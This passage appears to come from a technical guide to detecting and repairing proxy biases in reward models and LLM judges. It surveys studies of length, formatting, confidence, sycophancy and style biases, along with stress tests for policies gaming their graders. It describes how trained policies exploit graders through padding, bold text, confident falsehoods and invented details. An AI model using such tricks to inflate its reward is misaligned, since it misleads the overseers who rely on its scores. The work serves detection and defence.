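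The second reward model still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of all pairs, compared with 43% for the first. In 8% of pairs, the first model had agreed with the person and the second did not. Some of these disagreements may not be errors by the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo's labels showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. When its labels did show a difference and both reward models had disagreed with the person, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the person only 34% of the time. The human choices may have been noisy, or the language models may judge helpfulness similarly to each other but differently from people.

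The figure for harmlessness is more trustworthy than the one for eloquence. An appendix to the preprint *SEAL* (2024) reports that two smaller language models, which relabelled 1% of the data, largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on harmlessness, but their labels for sentiment and eloquence were sometimes uncorrelated with GPT-4 Turbo's. A different labeller might therefore have produced a different imprint for eloquence. The labelling prompt also omitted length, so some of the apparent effect of eloquence could be an effect of length.

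Revel and colleagues removed features with a variance inflation factor above 5. The factor is $1/(1-R_\tau^2)$, where $R_\tau^2$ is the share of a feature's variance that the other features predict, so the cutoff corresponds to a share above 80%. This is standard practice and keeps the coefficients stable. However, targets are hardest to distinguish from proxies when features overlap heavily, and removing one feature passes its effect to whichever similar features remain. If a scan drops length because it overlaps with thoroughness, it will attribute the effects of both to thoroughness. It is better to keep both features, report their joint contribution, and look for responses that have one without the other.

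A low factor does not rule out the problem either. In the invented example, the factor is only 1.6, and more than half of the explained variance still can't be assigned to either feature.

The researchers also tested whether the second reward model's choices depended on wording by having another language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Changes in how positive the text sounded were the only significant predictor of new disagreements.

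### Tasks with several steps

An agent that edits files and runs tests may receive a reward at each step. Centring by prompt is then no longer enough, because two reward functions can reward individual steps differently and still favour the same behaviour. For example, one might give a reward only for a finished task, while the other gives part of that reward at the halfway point and subtracts it at the end. If a function $\Phi$ gives each state a value, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the task discounts later rewards, adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ does not change which policy is best. Researchers call this potential shaping.

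If the developer has a trusted reward for the same task, a method called EPIC can compare the two without training a policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed it to ignore both potential shaping and differences in scale. EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form from which the shaping has been removed. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two over a sample of steps, and turns this into a distance:

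$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones, and a correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22. In a task with a single response, the shaping is a constant for each prompt, so removing it is the same as centring the rewards for each prompt.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much of the trusted reward a developer can lose by optimising the other reward instead. The proof requires that the sample cover the steps the optimised policies will take. Nobody knows these steps before training, so the researchers recommend a broad sample of plausible ones. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, including Gleave, later pointed out in *STARC* (2023) that the bound applies only to perfectly optimised policies. Under their own measure of loss, EPIC guarantees neither an upper nor a lower limit. Their alternative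 guarantees both, but it requires knowing how each action changes the environment.

EPIC also returns a single number, which does not show where two rewards differ. A developer who finds a large distance still needs a regression on the listed features to find out which of them is responsible.

### Training on the candidate explanation alone

A stronger test than regression is to build a reward from the suspected features alone, train a policy on it, and compare the result with a policy trained on the real reward. If the two policies improve about equally, the real reward may add little to those features. This requires a training run, but a small model may be enough.

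Singhal and colleagues ran such a test in 2023 on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). The policies had 7 billion parameters. The artificial reward was

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|,$$

which is highest when the answer has a target length of $L$ tokens (words or parts of words). They set $L$ at 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's language models, then compared each trained policy's answers with those of the starting policy. The policy trained on length won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

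Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of the reward gain from training remained among answers of similar length. They sorted answers from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each group. Improvements within groups accounted for 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers. When the policy wrote eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on the dataset.

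These results showed that the reward models depended heavily on length, but did not show that they measured only length. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer on average than those of the policy trained on length. That policy had therefore improved in some way besides length. The researchers suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting policy discouraged repetition, so the policy had to add description to reach the target length. The simulated annotators may also have favoured long answers, which would have helped both trained policies.

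Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, extended the test to a reward built from several readable features. They trained for up to 5,000 steps, whereas Singhal and colleagues had stopped after at most 400. They used Starling-RM-34B, a large open reward model, as the gold reward and checked the policy against it every 500 steps. Training on word count alone raised the gold reward for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then steadily lowered it. By the end, the average answer had grown from 126 tokens to 351, and answers had become much more repetitive.

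They then multiplied in further features: a penalty for repeated phrases, and a measure of how relevant the answer was to the question. For questions with a fixed answer, they replaced the length and relevance terms with similarity to a reference answer. To compare the versions, they calculated the rank correlation between the training reward and the gold reward across checkpoints. A value of 1 means that the two always rose together:

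| Reward used in training | Anthropic's helpfulness prompts | AlpacaFarm prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length and low repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length, low repetition and relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The same, with a separate rule for fixed answers | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Kim and Seo concluded that a policy could satisfy the gold reward by giving long, relevant answers to open questions and consistent answers to closed ones. But two rewards can train a policy in the same direction and still differ. On RewardBench, the complete version of the reward built from readable features picked the preferred answer in 59.5% of pairs, compared with 85.1% for Starling-RM-34B. The larger model must have used information that the readable features lacked. Kim and Seo also note that their gold reward is a reward model and may not match true quality.

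Not every later reward model depends as heavily on length as those Singhal and colleagues studied. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward across 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The longest response received the highest reward on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. Fein and colleagues measured rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.37 for two newer models on RewardBench 2. These figures are not directly comparable with Singhal and colleagues' 2023 figures, which were calculated within each prompt and then averaged, so developers should measure the correlation for their own reward signal.

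A developer who repeats the training test should run it well past the first few hundred steps, since a reward for word count looked useful at that point in Kim and Seo's experiment. The final evaluation also has to come from a source without the suspected bias, such as experts who have been warned about padding. Before any training, the developer can check how well the suspected feature alone predicts the preference labels. In the data used by Singhal and colleagues, always choosing the longer answer matched the label in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The learned reward models reached 61.5%, 70% and 80% respectively. On WebGPT, choosing the longer answer achieved about half of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

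## Changing one feature at a time

A regression can't separate the effects of two features that almost always appear together. To separate them, the developer can write the responses that the sample lacks. They take a response, change only the suspect feature, and have the grader score both versions. If the content is the same in both, any difference in score comes from that feature.

The size of that change means little by itself. A gain of 0.5 for adding bullet points is serious if a major factual error costs only 0.6, and less serious if the error costs 5. The developer therefore makes a second kind of edit, which keeps the length and format but damages the content, for instance by reversing a claim or removing a necessary step. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the two effects are

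$$\Delta_{\text{suspect}} = r(x,y_s)-r(x,y), \qquad \Delta_{\text{content}} = r(x,y)-r(x,y_c),$$

where $y_s$ is the version with the suspect feature added and $y_c$ is the version with damaged content. The developer averages each effect over a few hundred responses and reports it with a confidence interval. The scores need no centring, because both versions answer the same prompt.

It also helps to report the win rate, the share of pairs in which the version with the feature scores higher. A grader that always adds 0.01 for bold text has a win rate of 100%. Like a regression coefficient, both measures can hide opposite effects on different prompts, so the developer should also look at the spread of the differences.

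### Edits for five common suspects

| Feature | Edit | What stays the same | Result for an unbiased grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Expand a correct answer without adding information | Correctness, claims and formatting | The correct answer beats an incorrect one equally often in both versions |
| Formatting | Remove bold text, list markers or emojis | The words | No change, unless formatting is endorsed for the prompt |
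| Stated confidence | Add or remove a phrase that expresses doubt | The answer itself | Doubt lowers the score of a correct answer and raises that of a wrong one |
| Agreement with the user | Add the user's own guess to the prompt | The candidate answers | The correct answer keeps its lead |
| Answer order | Move the correct option, or swap two answers under comparison | The wording of each option | The same choice in every position |

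Fein and colleagues ran tests of all these kinds except formatting on five reward models: four recent ones and an older one from OpenAssistant. To test length, they used GSM8K, a set of school math problems. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and they kept one correct and one incorrect answer for each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance at picking the short correct answer over the incorrect one, but it picked the long correct answer much more often. Several of the newer models did worse with the long version. Their developers had chosen training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

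Formatting is often the easiest feature to edit, because a program can remove bold text without touching the words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected responses that contained one of six patterns and removed the pattern, which gave them 200 pairs for each. The win rates for four of the graders they tested were as follows, with ties counted as half a win:

| Pattern | GPT-4 Turbo | Skywork-Critic | ArmoRM | FsfairX |
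|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 99.25% | 98% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 75.75% | 88.75% | 50.5% | 68.5% |
| Emojis | 86.75% | 97.25% | 55% | 15% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 77.75% | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| Links | 87.25% | 75% | 27% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | 88.75% | 85% | 28.5% | 59.5% |

With 200 pairs, a grader that chooses the version with the feature between about 43% and 57% of the time may have no bias. ArmoRM, which rates several aspects of quality separately before combining them, was close to neutral on lists and emojis but chose bold text in 98% of pairs. A developer who finds no bias towards one kind of formatting therefore still has to test the others. The figures for links are harder to interpret, because removing a link can also remove a source that the reader needs. These graders are about two years old, and current ones may behave differently.

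To test stated confidence, Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and left others direct. The wrong answers are more informative, since preferring a direct correct answer is not necessarily a bias. All five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with doubt. The penalty for doubt was also large enough to change rankings, reducing the models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer by an average of 22.6% when that answer expressed uncertainty.

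For agreement with the user, the edit goes into the prompt. Scores for different prompts are not comparable, so the developer measures how far the wrong answer gains on the correct one:

$$\Delta_{\text{agree}} = \big[r(x',y_{\text{wrong}})-r(x',y_{\text{right}})\big]-\big[r(x,y_{\text{wrong}})-r(x,y_{\text{right}})\big].$$

Here $x'$ is the prompt with the user's wrong guess added. Fein and colleagues instead counted changes in ranking, using only questions on which the reward model chose the correct answer when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models ranked it above the correct one in 24% to 63% of cases.

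They also tried correct suggestions, which serve as a control. The OpenAssistant model agreed with a correct suggestion only 60% of the time, even though it had chosen the same answer without one. The added sentence must have affected its rankings in some way besides making it favour the user's view. A developer should therefore also test a neutral extra sentence as a control before attributing the whole change to sycophancy.

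Answer order matters for multiple-choice questions and for answers that list several options. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option among positions A to D and found differences of 2% to 28% between positions. They describe this bias as new in reward models, although researchers already knew of it in language models. LLM judges that compare two answers need a similar test, in which the developer submits each pair in both orders and counts a win only if the judge chooses the same answer both times.

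### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues used their pairs to measure how easily a reward model learns a formatting bias. They started from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed the samples that contained the pattern. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred response had the pattern and the other was the same response without it. They trained a new reward model on each mixture and measured its win rates:

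| Share of added pairs | Win rate for bold text, after adding bold pairs | Win rate for lists, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before filtering, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. Someone reading a sample of the data could easily miss a pattern that decides one pair in 140, but 200 edited pairs are enough to reveal its effect on the finished reward model.

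Policies trained on these reward models used the formatting more often. Zhang and colleagues found that methods that keep sampling from the policy as it changes increased the use of bold text and lists more than offline DPO did (offline DPO trains once on a fixed set of ranked responses). A policy used these patterns more even when its reward model had been trained without examples of either, so the grader still needs testing after the preference data has been cleaned.

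### When an edit changes too much

These comparisons depend on each edit changing only what the developer intended. A program that deletes the asterisks around bold text nearly meets this condition. But a language model asked to lengthen an answer may also add an example, correct an error or improve the style, and any of these may change the reward model's score.

In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) used two automatic checks to test whether an edit preserved meaning. They accepted an edit only if a similarity score between the original and edited texts exceeded 0.85 and a second model gave a probability above 0.7 that each text implied the other. Format edits also had to keep the number of tokens within 5% of the original. About 94% of format edits passed both meaning checks. Human raters judged about 87% of a sample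 to be equivalent in meaning, so a developer should still read some pairs. The checks worked least well on heavily condensed summaries.

Even an edit that keeps the meaning can change the style. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) reduces this problem by rewriting each response twice. If the original has bullets, a language model first rewrites it without them, then rewrites the result to put them back. The developer compares the two rewrites' scores and ignores the original's. Both rewrites have been through the language model, so they should share most of its unintended changes.

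Suppose, in an invented case, that bullets add 0.6 to the reward and the rewriter's smoother style adds 0.3:

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Original against first rewrite | First against second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with bullets | 2.0 | 1.7 (plain) | 2.3 (bulleted) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Starts plain | 1.4 | 2.3 (bulleted) | 1.7 (plain) | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The last two columns give the estimated effect of bullets. The simple comparison gives 0.3 or 0.9, depending on the direction of the edit, while the comparison between rewrites gives 0.6 in both directions. If removing a feature and adding it give very different estimates, the rewriter is probably changing something else as well.

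RATE works only to the extent that the other features are the same after the second rewrite as after the first. If each pass made the style smoother, some of the error would remain. The method also can't separate the feature's effect from the effects of changes that always accompany it. If the rewriter adds an introductory sentence whenever it adds bullets, the estimate includes the effect of that sentence.

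### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter and colleagues developed the Evaluator Stress Test to detect a policy that is exploiting its grader during training. At each checkpoint, the test takes a response $y$, creates five versions with different formatting and five with different wording, and measures how much the judge's score $J$ falls on average:

$$\Delta_{\text{fmt}} = \mathbb{E}\big[J(y)-J(T_{\text{fmt}}(y))\big], \qquad \Delta_{\text{cnt}} = \mathbb{E}\big[J(y)-J(T_{\text{cnt}}(y))\big].$$

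Here $T_{\text{fmt}}$ changes the format and $T_{\text{cnt}}$ paraphrases the text or extracts its main points. The test flags a response as gaming if

$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}+\epsilon} > 0.6,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In one example from the paper, a clear summary loses 0.08 when its format changes and 0.15 when its wording changes. This gives a $G$ of 0.35, so the summary passes.

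The ratio $G$ is meant to lie between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range if either sensitivity is negative. The paper's example of format exploitation has sensitivities of 0.31 and −0.12, which give a $G$ of about 1.6. The content edits also have to preserve meaning, and a good judge's scores should barely change after a paraphrase. Its content sensitivity would then be close to zero, so a very small sensitivity to formatting could push $G$ above the threshold. For a scan, it is better to use edits that damage the content and to report the two effects separately.

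The language-model experiments covered four tasks: summaries, instruction following, safety refusals and long answers with citations. Three people annotated 1,200 response pairs and found gaming in 17.1% of them. Akter and colleagues report that 74.2% of the pairs the test flagged involved gaming (precision), and that the test flagged 78.6% of all pairs that involved gaming (recall).

These figures match the paper's result for summaries graded by GPT-4, the best of eight combinations of task and judge, but other tables give 71.7% and 75.2% for the full set. They also come from a system that combined the edits with two other detectors, one that tracked whether the judge's agreement with people was falling and one that checked for correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. Removing the edits lowered the combined F1 score, which balances precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694, the largest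 drop from removing any one detector.

On their own, the format edits caught 76.4% of the gaming that depended on format, but only 12% to 18% of confident falsehoods, sycophantic agreement and invented citations, because changing the format leaves these intact. To catch them, a scan has to edit each feature directly.

In reinforcement learning outside language models, the method alters features of the environment that an agent might exploit. If a small change to the simulated physics makes a high reward disappear, the agent was probably using a bug. The paper reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. But an earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reported the same two figures for six detectors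 that look for signs such as unusual action sequences or a weakening correlation between the reward and the true objective. None of these detectors works by editing, so the figures are weak evidence for paired edits.

### Using the test before training

Before training, a developer using the Evaluator Stress Test has no series of checkpoints, so they can't track whether the judge's agreement with people is falling. They can instead edit responses from the starting policy and add examples written to exploit the grader. The threshold of 0.6 may not suit these responses, because Akter and colleagues chose it using labelled cases of gaming from policies in training.

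Gaming is also likely to be rarer before training, which lowers precision. If $\pi$ is the share of responses that involve gaming, $R$ is the recall, and $F$ is the share of honest responses that the test wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

With the paper's recall of 78.6% and a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, precision is about 72% when 17.1% of responses involve gaming, close to the reported figure. Precision falls to 40% when 5% of responses involve gaming and to 11% when 1% do. In a set of 10,000 responses, 1% is 100 cases of gaming. The test would catch about 79 of them and wrongly flag about 614 honest responses.

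Stricter checks on the edits only partly solve this. They reduced the false-alarm rate to 3.1% but also reduced recall to 71.3%. At a share of 1%, precision would still be only 19%.

A scan tests whether the grader rewards a feature. An average over several hundred edited pairs can show this even if no response in the sample is gaming the grader, so the scan doesn't need a verdict on every response. Individual flags are still useful for choosing which responses a person should read.

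### Using pairs to repair a reward model

Paired answers can also show where a reward model represents a bias. Fein and colleagues recorded the model's final internal activations on answers with a feature, such as extra length, and on answers without it. They subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to get a direction $p$, known as a probe. They then removed that direction from each activation $h$ before the model calculated its score:

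$$h_{\text{new}} = h-\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the part of the activation that lies along the probe disappears completely. The method doesn't require retraining.

The length probe came from mathematics answers but also worked on RewardBench 2, where the OpenAssistant model's rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, for one of the newer models, which had penalised wordy answers in the mathematics test. In a separate test, each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to each new GSM8K question. The average size of the correlation between length and reward within each question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

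The repair had little effect on general accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when Fein and colleagues removed the length, position and uncertainty probes together. The statistical test allowed a generous margin of up to 5 percentage points of loss. They did not train policies on the repaired rewards. Removing one bias can also strengthen another.

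The best strength also varied between models. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and measured whether each reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it could answer. For one Skywork model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with $\alpha=1$ but fell to almost zero with $\alpha=1.5$. For the model from the research institute AllenAI, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 with $\alpha=0.5$ but fell to 0.10 with $\alpha=1$. A developer would have to tune the strength on one set of questions and test it on another.

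No such repair worked for agreement with the user. Removing the probe could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses.

The second bias that Fein and colleagues describe as new, sensitivity to the style of particular language models, also looks hard to repair this way. They measured how likely each of 4,800 responses was under one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual language models. This is weaker evidence than a paired edit would give, because some models' typical responses may also be better. To separate style from quality, a developer could have several models rewrite the same answer and compare the scores.

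### Several features at once

A grader can pass every single-feature test and still prefer a bad answer that combines several cosmetic features. Consider these invented scores:

| | Plain | Bulleted |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Bad answer | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Better content raises the score by 1.5 in plain answers and 1.2 in bulleted ones. Adding bullets raises the score by 0.6 for the good answer and 0.9 for the bad one. Content has the larger effect in every comparison, so the bad answer with bullets still scores below the good plain answer.

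Now suppose a second cosmetic feature, such as a confident opening, also adds 0.9 to the bad answer's score. Alone, it would raise the score from 0.5 to 1.4, so it would pass the same test. But the two features together add 1.8 points, which is more than the 1.5-point difference due to content, so the bad answer reaches 2.3 and beats the good plain answer.

A good answer with bullets and a confident opening might still score highest. But on a hard question, the policy may rarely produce a good answer, while it can add those features to almost any response. Training would then reward the features much more often than better content.

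When two answers differ little in content, changing a single feature can reverse their ranking. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 ranked one answer below another, then above it once extra formatting was added. In one example, both answers gave the correct length of a building's shadow, but the answer GPT-4 initially preferred had slightly more rigorous working.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly. Five features that can each be present or absent give 32 versions of an answer, and ten give 1,024. Starting with the extreme case takes fewer tests. The developer adds every suspect feature to a bad answer and compares it with a plain good one. If the bad answer wins, the developer removes the features one at a time to find the smallest combination that still wins. The bad answer could even have no content, since some judges accept that too.

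If the bad answer loses, the developer should still test the features in pairs, because their effects can cancel out. For instance, a penalty for length could mask a large bonus for bold text when an answer has both features. Five features give only ten pairs, and testing them also shows whether two features together add more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

The developer also needs to use a realistic difference in content for these comparisons. An answer with an obvious error might score 1.5 points below a correct one, while the content of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt might typically change the score by only 0.3 points. The 0.6-point bonus for bullets would then be enough to reverse many of the rankings that training uses.

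## Finding proxies that are on neither list

Regressions and paired edits can only test features that someone has listed. Fein and colleagues, for example, found signs that the reward models they tested preferred the style of particular language models, a feature few designers would have listed. A developer should search for unlisted features when the features on the two lists leave much of the variation in scores unexplained and a second round of grading rules out noise as the cause.

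A search is also worthwhile when the lists explain the scores well, because a rare feature adds little to the variance. If a feature appears in a share $p$ of responses, independently of the other features, and adds $b$ points to the score, its contribution to the variance is

$$p(1-p)\,b^2.$$

A feature that raises the reward by one standard deviation but appears in only 1% of responses accounts for about 1% of the reward's variance. A regression could explain 95% of the variance without including that feature, and the policy could still learn to put it in every answer.

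To find unlisted proxies, the developer can compare the responses to each prompt that scored furthest above the regression's prediction with those that scored furthest below it. If an unlisted proxy overlaps with length, the regression will have attributed part of the proxy's effect to length, so it helps to compare the responses with the highest and lowest raw scores as well. Reading a few hundred responses by hand is a reasonable start. Automated methods can cover more. Some need only scores, while others need the reward model's weights or a working training environment.

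### Asking a language model for explanations

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched using only prompts, responses and scores. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, on synthetic prompts about 20 topics. The search has four steps:

1. A language model reads several scored responses to a prompt and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions do not mention bias, because it might then repeat biases it had read about.
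2. Another model rewrites responses to add or remove each feature. The reward model scores both versions, and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the better one.
3. The system keeps the features that the reward model favours most and the judge favours least, and a language model writes variations on them. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.
4. On new prompts, three rewriting models from different companies make the edits. A feature survives if the reward model significantly favours it and the judge significantly disfavours it.

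Seventeen candidates from seven topics remained after a manual check removed duplicates and harmless features. Ten of them had significant effects on both the reward model and the judge in a final test, which used unseen prompts and a stricter threshold. The other seven had passed the previous test, so a developer should set aside some prompts for a final test.

One result was that the reward model favoured triple spaces between words in answers about political opinions. This finding began with a typo in one response, which led the language model to propose "spelling errors" as a feature. Spelling errors lowered the reward, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it even more. The variation after that, extra spaces, raised the reward by 0.91. A search that dropped every feature with a negative effect in the first round would have missed it.

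A correct explanation can still be too narrow. For questions about invented events, the search produced the hypothesis that the reward model gave higher rewards to responses with a quotation attributed to an official. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader category, specific false details about the event, and found that these raised the reward by 2.52 points on average. The judge preferred the version with such details in only 16% of pairs. If the suspect list had included only quotations, a repair might have left the broader bias in place.

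To check what the search would miss, Wang and colleagues added known biases to a reward model. The language model could often identify the relevant feature even when the added noise was much larger than the bias. It did best when a fair share of the responses, but not nearly all, had the feature. This test covered only three formatting and phrasing features, with ten trials at each setting. The main results also come from a single family of reward models.

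### Training a model to explain scores

A general-purpose language model often gives plausible but wrong explanations of why a reward model scored one response above another. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained smaller models to explain the scores better by testing their explanations against the reward model. They first trained the smaller models to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of 4,825 pairs of responses. The smaller models then proposed several explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs, and a language model made two edits to test each explanation. It added the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the reward, and removed the feature from the higher-scoring response, which should lower it. The researchers then trained the smaller models to prefer explanations that passed both tests over those that did not.

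On 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's own proposals and 19% to 23% of explanations chosen from a fixed list of attributes.

A pass is weak evidence by itself, because even a small change in the right direction counts. If an edit has no consistent effect and the two results are independent, an explanation will pass both tests by luck 25% of the time. If correct explanations always pass and incorrect ones pass 25% of the time, a 45% pass rate would mean that about 27% of explanations were correct and about four in ten passes were luck. A developer should therefore repeat each edit on a few hundred responses and measure the average effect before accepting an explanation.

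To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and came from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 then grouped the remaining explanations into six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What the response adds |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | The same point again in other words |
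| Polished prestige style | More formal or technical wording |
| Contextual mirroring | A restatement of details that the user gave |
| Scope broadening | Related topics or uses that the user did not ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Stronger wording than the content justifies |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | A precise range or confidence figure |

The prompt that produced the initial explanations named unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts. Three of the six mechanisms closely match those hints, so they were not really unlisted. Mirroring, scope broadening and quantified uncertainty are more useful additions. Quantified uncertainty also shows why specific descriptions help. Decisive wording and a stated margin of error may both raise the reward, but a single measure of confidence would count them in opposite directions and could miss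 both effects.

He and colleagues used the mechanisms found for each reward model to build training data. GPT-4o added a mechanism to the response that people had rejected, and the reward model then learned to keep preferring the better response. This produced between 528 and 811 usable pairs per model, which the researchers mixed with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs. As a control, they trained another copy of each model on the same total amount of ordinary data. The table gives scores on two benchmarks of resistance to superficial features:

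| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

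The ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, most of the improvement for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B required the targeted data. Skywork, which started with the highest scores, gained about a point on each benchmark. Scores on JudgeBench, a test of general ability, changed by −1.3 to +1.7 points. These benchmarks test the reward models, not the behavior of policies trained with those models.

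### Scoring every possible word

Another search that needs only scores is to submit every token in the reward model's vocabulary as a separate answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models with vocabularies of roughly 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Their main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

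One model's highest-scoring answers included "love" and "wonder", while another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The lowest-scoring answers were more informative. One model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words about violence, and the other mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to ordinary terms for minority groups. In a related test, users of a public ranking website had ranked "Black people" about 203rd among more than 7,000 items, but the reward models ranked it about 6,591st on average. The website's users are not a representative sample, but the gap is large enough to justify a direct test.

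Christian and colleagues also compared opposite questions and found that a few answers, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well as both the best thing ever and the worst thing ever. If noncommittal answers score well whatever the question, vagueness belongs on the list of suspected proxies. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After adjustment for how positive or negative a word was, this effect remained significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest" prompt and eight for the "worst" prompt. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses the same exhaustive search and attributes differences in reward models' values to the language models they were built from.

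An exhaustive search isn't practical for longer answers, because 128,000 tokens make more than 16 billion two-token combinations. Christian and colleagues instead started from a short string and repeatedly swapped tokens, using the reward model's gradients to choose the swaps, which requires access to the weights. Many of the resulting strings were ungrammatical or full of emojis, and a language model would rarely write them. They can suggest features to test, but the developer should check those features in normal answers.

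### Looking inside the reward model

A reward model represents a response internally as thousands of numbers, called activations, and each number usually contributes to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. If $x$ is the list of activations, the network computes

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b,$$

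where TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, many come to correspond to something recognisable, such as an apology or a web address. The network does not name them. A person or a language model reads the passages that activate each feature and writes a label.

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, using about 32,000 features for each of six layers. They took the 2,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data with the largest differences in reward, estimated every feature's effect on the reward, and then switched off the 300 most important features one at a time. Web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know" lowered the reward. An exchange of thanks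 raised it, as did a statement that the user was right and the model was wrong, even when the statement was added to a correct answer.

The model probably learned some of these habits from the preference data. One commenter on the work counted 940 pairs in which a web address appeared only in the rejected response and 199 in which one appeared only in the preferred response. Other readers thought the features were superficial, and Riggs agreed that the reward model was weak, so a modern one may have fewer such habits. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a 2025 paper by Movva and colleagues that Wang and colleagues cite, applies sparse autoencoders to preference data itself to learn readable descriptions of it. A developer who finds an unwanted pattern in the data can correct it before training a reward model.

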